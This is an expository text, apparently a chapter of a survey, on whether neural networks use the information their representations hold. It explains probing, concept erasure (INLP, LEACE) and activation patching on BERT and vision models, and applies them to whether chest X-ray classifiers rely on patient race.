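where F is an ordinary stack of neural network layers. To reverse the block, one reads *b* from the new *a*, computes F(b) again and subtracts it from the new *b*. For example, if a = 3, b = 5 and F squares its input, the block outputs 5 and 28, and subtracting 25 from 28 recovers the 3. This works even though squaring cannot itself be undone, because it loses the sign.

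On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the invertible network's top answer was wrong 24.7 percent of the time, the same as for a standard 50-layer ResNet. But it had 181 million weights, compared with 26 million for the ResNet. A version with 29 million weights had an error rate of 26.7 percent, compared with 25.2 percent for a similar network that was not fully invertible. Jacobsen and colleagues suspect that more engineering would narrow this gap.

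The network loses information only at the end, when it averages over positions in the image and converts the result into class scores. Before that, it gradually moves images of the same class closer together and different classes further apart. An accurate classifier needs to make the class easy to read, but it can do so without deleting the other information in the image. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary classifiers keep everything, since many include steps that cannot be reversed, or that a compact vector could, since the representations here have at least as many numbers as the image.

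### What it costs to prepare for unknown tasks

Information that one task does not need may be necessary for the next. Furutanpey and Bunte give an example that would apply to the charity if it graded birds by size from 0 to 5, with all six grades equally common. (Their version also has noisy labels, which do not affect the following counts.) Reporting whether the grade is at least 2 takes 0.92 bits per bird on average. Also reporting whether it is at least 3 raises the total to 1.46 bits, while reporting whether it is at least 4 instead raises it to 1.58 bits. A charity that might later ask about any threshold has to keep the full grade, which takes 2.58 bits.

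Discarding information to save bits on the first task can make a later task impossible to do perfectly. Suppose the encoder merges grade 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and 4 with 5. Its output still shows whether the grade is at least 2 or at least 4. But it doesn't distinguish grade 2 from grade 3, so a classifier using that output will be wrong about whether the grade is at least 3 for at least one bird in six.

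In practice, preserving extra information can take many more bits than the theoretical minimum. Furutanpey and Bunte compressed the early features of an ImageNet network, aiming to preserve either 30 broad classes alone or also the 240 finer classes within them. The codecs they selected used 0.198 and 0.267 bits per pixel, or about 9,900 and 13,400 bits for a 224-by-224-pixel image. If the fine classes were equally common, naming one within a known broad class would take only 3 bits. The second codec used about 3,500 more bits than the first because it transmitted features for a network to process rather than the class label. The comparison is imperfect, since the lower-rate codec lost more accuracy than Furutanpey and Bunte allowed, even on the broad classes.

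Stiles and Wornell (2026) examine when such generality is worth the bits it uses. Suppose an input has 16 independent, normally distributed features and the representation can hold 16 bits. A generalist representation uses 1 bit for each feature, which reduces each feature's uncertainty (variance) to a quarter of its original value. A specialist that uses 4 bits for each of four features reduces their variance to 1/256 but holds no information about the other 12. If the later tasks depend mainly on those four, the specialist does better. With 160 bits, the generalist reduces the variance of every feature to about a millionth, while the specialist still holds no information about the other 12.

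The same crossover appeared with photographs of faces. The specialist preserved information about five attributes, such as wavy hair and high cheekbones, while the generalist was designed to preserve a general image network's features as a whole. On four other attributes, including smiling and wearing glasses, the specialist did better when few bits were available, but the generalist overtook it at about 17 bits with one compression method and 21 with another.

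The best priorities can also change with the bit budget when the set of tasks is fixed. In another experiment, Stiles and Wornell trained an encoder on pictures of simple shapes. Predicting a shape's horizontal position was a common task that needed moderate precision, and predicting its vertical position was a rarer task that needed high precision. The encoder's representation gave the horizontal position more accurately below about 5.3 bits and the vertical position more accurately above that. General-purpose encoders usually output hundreds or thousands of numbers, so their budgets are probably well above the range in which a specialist has the advantage. A developer who doesn't know the later tasks can then reasonably keep information that most of them will not need.

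## How can one tell whether a model uses what it holds?

To find out whether a model uses a decodable property, researchers change the representation and see whether the output changes. Suppose a probe can predict a bird's sex from the vectors of the charity's encoder. To test whether the head relies on sex when it names the family, the charity could remove the information about sex from each vector, keep everything else, and pass the altered vectors to the head. If the head makes more mistakes, it was relying on sex or on something else that the charity removed along with it. If the answers stay the same, the head probably didn't need that information. The same question arises for X-ray encoders that reveal a patient's race and for probes meant to detect deception.

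The hard part is changing one property and nothing else, because a representation rarely stores each property in a coordinate of its own.

### Erasing a property

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), uses probes to find what to remove. For a property with two values, the steps are:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights form a vector θ, and its answer depends only on how far each representation *r* extends along θ.
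2. Remove that component from every representation: r′ = r − (θ·r / θ·θ) θ. For example, if θ is (1, 1), then (2, 1) becomes (0.5, −0.5), and the probe can no longer tell the altered vectors apart.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors, and repeat until no new probe beats guessing the most common value.

One round is seldom enough, because several directions may each carry part of the property. Properties with more values also take more directions per round, so the total can reach several hundred, which is probably more than necessary. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) found that a probe needed only 4 to 10 dimensions of BERT's 768-dimensional vectors to come within five points of its best accuracy on 45 parts of speech.

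Later methods remove much less. Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), computes the average vector for each value of the property and removes the directions that separate these averages in one step. In tests on gender, it blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining information less.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that, under log loss and other convex losses, a linear classifier cannot beat a constant guess at predicting a property if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of that property. The "if" direction holds because a linear classifier's average output for a group of examples with the same value equals its output for the group's average vector, and under a convex loss, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average output. So if all groups have the same average vector,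 a classifier that always gives the output for that vector does at least as well.

The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

r′ = r − W⁺PW(r − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that then correlate with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a property with two values. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360.

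### Replacing instead of erasing

An intervention can also give the property a different value. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced AlterRep, which reuses INLP's probes but moves each vector to the other side of their decision boundaries. When they used it to alter BERT's information about where relative clauses begin and end, BERT's word predictions changed in a way consistent with English grammar. Gradient-based methods use a non-linear probe instead, and adjust the vector in small steps, within a fixed limit, until the probe predicts the desired value.

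*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own output layer instead of a probe. To change a subject from singular to plural, the method adjusts the vector so that the output layer favours "are" over "is". This is a sensible way to steer a model but a weaker test of whether the model uses the information it holds. Because the method accepts any change that moves the output, it could succeed even if the model had no separate representation of number.

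Activation patching takes the replacement from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs of a language model:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved one.

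If the model is now more likely to answer "Paris", the replaced vector carried information that affects the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. Activation patching needs no probe, but it replaces everything stored at that place, so the result is evidence about a particular property only if the two inputs differ in little else.

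### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. In their main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right 94 percent of the time. They erased one property at a time from the final layer's vectors and measured accuracy again.

Two controls help explain a drop in accuracy after the directions that encode a property are removed. The first is to remove the same number of random directions, which shows how much harm any removal of that size would do. The second is to give the model the true value of the erased property as an extra input and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. The table gives accuracies in percent.

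| Property | Probe | Directions removed | Words, property erased | Words, random directions removed | Words, property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
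| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing, but erasing this information did not make BERT any worse at predicting words. Erasing information about the 45 parts of speech cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 12 percent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56 percent. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much erasing the property hurt word prediction (p = 0.871).

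Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. The damage also exactly follows the number of directions removed, from 738 for grammatical relations down to 22 for the ends of phrases. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to rank the properties by importance. Phrase starts are still a clear example of information that a probe can read and that can be erased without harm.

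The errors also suggest that the erasure affected part of speech in particular. When BERT had to guess hidden words, as it does in training, erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 74 points on conjunctions but only 9 on nouns. This makes sense because English has far fewer conjunctions than nouns, so knowing that a word is a conjunction narrows the choice much more. After the erasure, BERT also predicted a noun or verb in place of 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200.

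BERT may also make slight use of phrase boundaries when words are hidden. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points from 57.7 percent, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4 points.

### Smaller erasures, smaller effects

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and did not reproduce the result for the 45 parts of speech. They then tried the more precise methods.

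| Study | Method | Directions removed | Words, property erased, % | Words, random directions removed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | INLP | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

INLP needed 765 directions this time, almost the whole space, and removing random directions did more harm than erasing the property. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to randomness in INLP's probe training. With mean projection and LEACE, the original conclusion holds again, but the losses are 29 and 23 points instead of 82. Most of the original drop therefore probably came from removing other information along with the property.

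Two of the three researchers had helped develop mean projection, but LEACE, which others developed, gave similar results. The researchers could not retest phrase boundaries because the original data were unavailable, so the evidence that BERT does not use these boundaries at the final layer still comes from INLP.

### Correlated properties and hidden traces

Even a precise erasure method removes whatever correlates with the property it erases. If most of the charity's duck photographs show males, erasing information about sex will also remove some of what distinguishes ducks from other birds. The head may then misclassify ducks even if it never used their sex to identify them.

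Restoring the true property, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a partial check. The extra input and retraining raised accuracy by three or four points even without erasure, so full recovery would mean about 97 or 98 percent, and the 92.7 percent for the 45 parts of speech is an incomplete recovery. With mean projection or LEACE, accuracy recovered to 96.8 percent. A related erasure method, SPLINCE, avoids some of the damage by preserving the covariance between the representation and the task's label, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* explains. The charity could use it to erase sex while keeping the linear relation between the vectors and the families.

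Linear erasure can also miss part of the property. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every female and is −1 or +1 equally often for males. The coordinate averages zero for both sexes, so LEACE doesn't change it, but a head with a hidden layer could use its absolute value to tell the sexes apart perfectly.

BERT's later layers seem to recover erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Those layers may have recovered the information from non-linear traces or from the vectors of neighbouring words. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent all non-linear recovery of a property without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

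Non-linear traces of the property matter less if only one linear layer follows the erasure. One can also erase the property at every layer, so that later layers are less likely to rebuild it.

### Representations outside the normal range

An intervention may produce a vector that no real input would, and the model's response to it may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose natural representations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural vectors in practice.

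An intervention can produce an unnatural vector, unlike those the model computes from ordinary inputs. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the vector activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. The output may then change as expected for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter language model by penalising unnatural vectors while they trained the intervention, without making the intervention less accurate. They present this as a first step.

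Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer may have caused this kind of damage in the *LEACE* experiments. The loss of the largest Pythia model rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, compared with 0.63 after random erasure. A model that predicted tokens only from their frequencies would have a loss of 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information cannot by itself make a model worse than that, so the erasure must have disrupted something else. The LLaMA models' losses after erasure were 1.73 to 1.96, below the frequency-only loss of 2.90 for those models, so their results are easier to interpret.

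### Where and when the model uses a property

Elazar and colleagues erased information about phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer, but they suggest that the model may process this information earlier. When they erased it from earlier layers, with the words hidden, erasing it in the middle of the network caused the largest losses.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested where BERT uses number to pick the singular or plural form of a hidden verb, a task that cannot be solved without it. In a sentence about "the boy with the keys", for example, the verb has to agree with "boy". Erasing number from the subject's vector hurt performance only up to layer 8, while erasing it from the verb's vector hurt only after layer 9. By then, BERT had passed the information from the subject to the verb. A probe could still read number from the subject's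 vector in the later layers, where it no longer affected the choice of verb form.

The test also has to erase the right directions. BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, so erasing the verbs' directions from a noun didn't affect performance. A researcher who had tried only that would have wrongly concluded that BERT doesn't use the noun's number. The same result suggests that erasing directions doesn't in itself damage the model.

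### Erasing the answer itself

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew which properties mattered. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single noun phrase. For example, "I saw a heron" implies "I saw a bird", but "I did not see a heron" does not imply "I did not see a bird". The right answer depends only on how the two noun phrases are related and on whether the context reverses the direction of the inference, as negation does.

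Both properties were decodable from the vector that the head reads. Rozanova and colleagues erased them with INLP, separately and together, and then erased the answer itself. For a version of the language encoder RoBERTa that was originally right 79.8 percent of the time, the results were:

| Erased | Accuracy afterwards, % |
|---|---|
| Relation between the noun phrases | 79.9 |
| Type of context | 79.7 |
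| Both | 80.1 |
| The answer | 78.2 |

After INLP was applied to erase the answer, its probes were right only 41 percent of the time, while the head was still right 78 percent of the time. The head could not do this without any information about the answer, so INLP must have left some behind. If the head is a single linear layer, as Rozanova and colleagues describe it, then the probes missed information that a linear classifier can use. Otherwise, the head may be using non-linear traces. In another version of RoBERTa, erasing the answer did lower accuracy, by 16.5 points.

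Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removes too few directions when a property has only two or three values and the representation is large and redundant. The same doubt applies to phrase boundaries in BERT, which also have two values. Rozanova and colleagues propose the reverse test, which keeps only the directions that the probes find. Accuracy rose quickly as they kept more directions for the answer or for both properties together, but with directions for the type of context alone it rose little faster than with random ones. They also warn against relying on a single random control, because as few as three random dimensions were sometimes enough for full accuracy and sometimes not.

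Redundancy can mislead activation patching too. Suppose two coordinates store the same fact, and the head answers "yes" if either is on. The answer then changes only if both are switched off. More generally, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time cannot show whether its effect would be the same after another component had changed. Testing this requires changing both. When they did so for two connected components of a well-studied circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, the effect of the later one typically changed by less than 3 percent. The single-component measurement was therefore reliable there, but its reliability has to be checked in other cases.

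### How reliable are the methods?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score interventions with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention. They use three measures, each from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is how closely the validation probe's prediction for the target property matches the intended one. If an intervention should make a subject plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If it should erase number, the probe ought to give each value 0.5, and a probability of 0.9 means a completeness of only 0.2.
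- Selectivity is how little the predictions for other properties change.
- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

In the test, BERT had to choose between singular and plural verbs. Each method was meant to alter BERT's encoding of the subject's grammatical number without altering its encoding of the number of a nearby noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The table shows each method's final-layer scores at that method's most reliable setting. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are gradient-based, and RLACE is another linear erasure method.

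| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replacement, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replacement, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Replacement, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

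AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, which is good evidence that BERT uses information about whether the subject is singular or plural. In the first nine layers, the gradient-based methods were more reliable than AlterRep, but no method did well in every layer.

Replacement scored better than erasure even when both used the same probes, as AlterRep and INLP do. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because an erased vector corresponds to no possible input. A sentence about a boy can be changed into one about boys, but not into one whose subject is neither singular nor plural. A validation probe trained only on natural vectors may therefore be overconfident about an erased one, so the low completeness scores may exaggerate how much information erasure leaves behind. The comparison covers only one task and two properties, and does not include LEACE. Still, replacement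 seems the better test when a property has a natural alternative value.

### Counting objects in pictures

Activation patching also gives clues to how the count reaches the output in the object-counting vision transformer of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and gives each patch a vector. It also has a class token, an additional vector from which the head computes the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-layer network on images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it always gave the right count.

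They then took an image with two shapes, A and B, and removed B to make a second image. Patching B's vector from the first image into the second changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, patching A's vector had the same effect, although A was present in both images. A's vector must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the image by then. Patching A's vector from the second image into the first changed the count from 2 to 1. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

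The mismatch between probes and patching extended to the class token:

| Vector | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a shape | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| At a shape | Final | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token | Middle | About 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token | Final | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

A plausible explanation is that the network passes information from the shapes to the class token in the middle layers. Patching the class token at that stage has no effect because later layers keep updating it, and patching the shapes in the final layers is too late because the class token already has their information.

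There is strong evidence that information can be decodable yet have no effect, but the evidence that information can have an effect without being decodable is weaker. The probes had only about 750 training images, so a larger sample might have revealed more about the count in the middle layers. Patching also replaced the whole vector, which may have contained partial information that the network had not yet turned into a count. In images with more shapes, patching often moved the answer towards the right number without reaching it, which fits that explanation.

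### What each result permits

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a successful intervention supports a claim about that intervention under the conditions tested, but does not show that researchers have found the mechanism behind the behaviour. The conclusions in the table likewise apply only to one layer, one task and the methods used. They also hold only if the intervention had a larger effect than a random change of the same size.

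| Can a probe read the property? | Does changing it affect the output? | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the property here, or something that the intervention changed along with it. |
| Yes | No | There is no evidence that the model uses the property here. It may have used it earlier, or it may read a copy that the intervention missed. |
| No | Yes | The altered part of the representation matters. The probe may be too weak, or that part may hold something else that affects the output. |
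| No | No | There is no evidence that the representation holds the property or that the model uses it here. A stronger probe or a different intervention could still find either. |

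## If a medical image encoder holds a patient's race, does its diagnosis depend on it?

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally cannot do. Chest X-ray classifiers also make different errors for different racial groups. These findings suggest that the classifiers might use race in their diagnoses, and several research groups have looked for evidence of this.

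Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, used three large collections of chest X-rays to train networks to recognise whether a patient was Asian, Black or White. The networks' AUROC, a ranking measure on which chance is 0.5, was 0.97 to 0.99 on new images from the collection a network was trained on and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from the other collections.

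They also tested several simple explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and disease labels with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUROC for Black patients at about 0.95. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

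The features a network uses to predict race may differ between kinds of image. In heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of race were less accurate, transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) separated anatomy from image contrast, which depends on how the scan was taken, and found that the demographic information in the contrast was often useless at other sites.

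### Why the last-layer test cannot settle use

In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) replaced the last layer of a disease-detection network with a linear probe and trained it to predict race, keeping the other layers frozen. The probe's AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that disease models probably learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The published version similarly states that models "appear to make use of this capability", citing disparities found in earlier studies.

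Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) object in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the test cannot support this conclusion. Suppose an encoder outputs two independent, normally distributed numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with mean zero and the same variance. A patient is ill if x₁ + x₂ is positive, and belongs to a certain group if x₁ − x₂ is positive. A disease head with weights (1, 1) always diagnoses correctly, and the test succeeds because a new last layer with weights (1, −1) always predicts the group correctly. But the sum and the difference are independent, so the diagnosis does not depend on the group. The test would also succeed if illness and group depended on the same combination of x₁ and x₂, and then the diagnosis would reveal the group.

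The preprint *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) gives results for four encoders on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. The table shows the AUROC for predicting race after retraining only the last layer.

| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
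| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race could be predicted about as well from an encoder trained without medical images as from one trained to detect disease. Leaving the other racial groups out of training also made almost no difference, as with the face classifiers trained on a single race. The score therefore shows that race is easy to extract from general image features. It is not evidence that the encoder learned to recognise race from the disease task, let alone that the head uses race to make a diagnosis.

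### Where the gaps between groups came from

Glocker and colleagues then looked at the errors, using 127,118 scans from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions and examined its outputs for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, and "no finding", which means the scan shows no disease. A false positive for "no finding" occurs when the model classifies an ill patient as healthy.

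They set the decision threshold for each output so that the false-positive rate over all patients was 20 percent. For "no finding", the rate for Black patients was about 23 percent on CheXpert and 25 percent on MIMIC-CXR. For pleural effusion, it was about 16 and 15 percent. The AUROC was mostly similar across groups, so the model usually ranked patients about equally well within each group, but using the same threshold for every group produced different false-positive rates.

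To find out whether the model or the mix of patients caused these gaps, they tested each model on the other hospital's scans. The gaps stayed largely the same, which suggests the mix of patients caused them. They then resampled the test scans so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and rates of disease. The gaps for "no finding" nearly vanished, but those for pleural effusion remained, and on CheXpert the model was also worse at ranking Black patients.

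Glocker and colleagues trained one multitask network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race helped with diagnosis, training on it explicitly might improve disease detection, but the AUROC for disease hardly changed. They acknowledge that an ordinary disease model might already have been using all the racial information it needed. They reply that the multitask network predicted race much better than the last-layer test did, by about 0.17 in AUROC, so the ordinary model encoded race less strongly. This is weak evidence about whether the ordinary model used race for diagnosis, since a classification head can rely on a faint signal.

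Finally, they inspected the representations' principal components, or main directions of variation. In the ordinary disease model, the first component separated healthy from diseased scans. Patients of different races and sexes overlapped along it, while younger patients clustered towards the "no finding" end. In the multitask network, sex was most visible in the first component, disease in the second, and race in the third and fourth. The main directions for race and disease were therefore at right angles, as principal components always are.

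This makes heavy use of race less likely but does not rule it out, because a head can use directions along which the vectors vary very little. In statistical tests, the pleural effusion output was also distributed differently for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models use race, but warn that they may have missed weak effects. Resampling also cannot correct wrong labels, so if doctors had systematically missed a disease in one group, a model that repeated their mistakes would look accurate.

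### Do models that hold more demographic information have larger gaps?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. For each model, they measured how well a linear probe could predict the attribute and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups.

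Models from which a probe could better predict an attribute tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold demographic information without using it, but still conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlations are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because training settings that make an encoder retain more detail of every kind could raise both the probe's score and the gap.

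Some training methods closed the gaps within MIMIC-CXR with little loss in AUROC. DANN trains the encoder to make the attribute hard for an adversary to predict from the representation, much like the censoring of face classifiers. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups on which the model performs poorly, and isn't designed to remove anything from the representation. Its success shows that a smaller gap need not mean the attribute is gone from the encoder. Closing the gaps also made the reliability of the models' predicted probabilities differ more across groups.

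The improvements did not transfer consistently to other hospitals. Across 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the correlation between a model's gap at the original hospital and its gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 to −0.50, and was negative for five combinations. One model for "no finding" had almost no gap between the sexes on CheXpert but a gap of 3.2 percentage points on MIMIC-CXR, where its false-positive rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than on CheXpert. The model was the same on both datasets, so the information it encoded about sex cannot by itself explain the new gap.

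Reducing the encoding did help on average. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model using only data from the original hospital. Choosing the model that encoded the least about the attribute led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap at new sites. This is a good practical reason to prefer models that encode less about the attribute, but the evidence on race is limited. Only one of the five external collections recorded race, so just 8 of the 42 settings involved it.

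### Foundation models for chest X-rays

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large encoder pretrained for use in many tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a probe on one such model with three radiologists and found that the model held demographic information "beyond human levels". Three studies from 2026 examine whether this information affects diagnosis.

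In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 models, each a linear head on one of nine frozen encoders, to detect 13 findings. At each of two hospitals, none of the models had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 scans without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. They found the same pattern with 22 encoders they pretrained themselves, some on racially balanced data, and with an encoder with random weights.

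This pattern arises when one group's scores are higher overall. If a head added the same amount to every Black patient's score, the ranking within the group would not change, but more of those patients would cross the threshold. The scores could also be higher because the patients are older or sicker. The random encoder doesn't show which explanation is right, since random encoders reveal race too.

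Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed attributes from the representations of six encoders. They predicted each vector from the attribute with a linear regression, subtracted the prediction and trained a new head on what was left. Before removal, a probe could tell Black from White patients with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the AUROC for diagnosis by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.77, yet removing it lowered the diagnostic AUROC by 0.018. The strength of an attribute's statistical association with the finding being diagnosed explained about half of the variation in these losses, and its decodability explained very little more.

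Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE, the linear erasure method, to remove age, race and sex together from two encoders. They then trained heads with a hidden layer and measured how much more often the model classified ill patients as healthy in one group than in another. In the table comparing the two studies, Kim and colleagues' gap is the difference in AUROC between the best and worst of four racial groups.

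| Study | Removed | Gap measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Race | Race, AUROC | 0.071 | 0.070 |
| Kim and colleagues | Race and two heart conditions | Race, AUROC | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| Askari and Golnari, BiomedCLIP | Age, race and sex | Black–White, missed disease | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| Askari and Golnari, RAD-DINO | Age, race and sex | Black–White, missed disease | 0.106 | 0.096 |
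| Askari and Golnari, BiomedCLIP | Age, race and sex | Under 40, missed disease | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| Askari and Golnari, RAD-DINO | Age, race and sex | Under 40, missed disease | 0.136 | 0.101 |

Erasure clearly reduced the gap for patients under 40, whom the models underdiagnosed most. The larger of the two reductions in the Black–White gap is inconclusive because its confidence interval includes zero. Even if the reduction is real, it could come from removing age information, since Black patients in CheXpert are younger on average.

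The results of Kim and colleagues are less reassuring than they look, because a gap in AUROC reflects little of what happens at the threshold, where Lotfinia and colleagues found the differences. The gap is also partly noise, since the best and worst of several small groups will differ somewhat even if the model works equally well for all of them. The four groups' AUROCs were nearly equal when averaged over findings and models, ranging from 0.752 to 0.767.

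Neither method removed all the information about race. A non-linear probe could still recover race with an AUROC of 0.91 after the regression method and 0.67 from RAD-DINO after LEACE. Both studies also trained new heads on the altered vectors, which tests whether a head can perform well without the removed information. A hospital wants to know whether its existing head uses that information, and these tests don't show that, because a new head may do just as well by relying on other features.

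### What would show that a diagnosis depends on race

The most direct test would change the information about race in the representation while keeping the trained head fixed. For a linear head, let **w** be the weights for a disease and **d** the average difference between the vectors of Black and White patients of the same age, sex and state of health. Moving a patient's vector by **d** changes the model's log-odds of disease by **w**·**d**. If **w**·**d** is 0.3, a predicted risk of 20 percent would rise to 25 percent. If it is close to zero, the head makes little use of the average difference between the groups.

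A large effect would still need checks. Random changes of the same size should have less effect, and the change should leave other properties, such as disease severity and patient position, as they were. The effect should also account for much of the gap in error rates, at more than one hospital. Even then, the result would concern image features that correlate with race, not race itself, which Gichoya and colleagues define as a social, political and legal construct.

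*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* uses multitask training to vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute, then checks whether measures of fairness change with it. This is more informative than a single probe score, but less direct than altering the vectors of a finished model, because retraining can also change other features.

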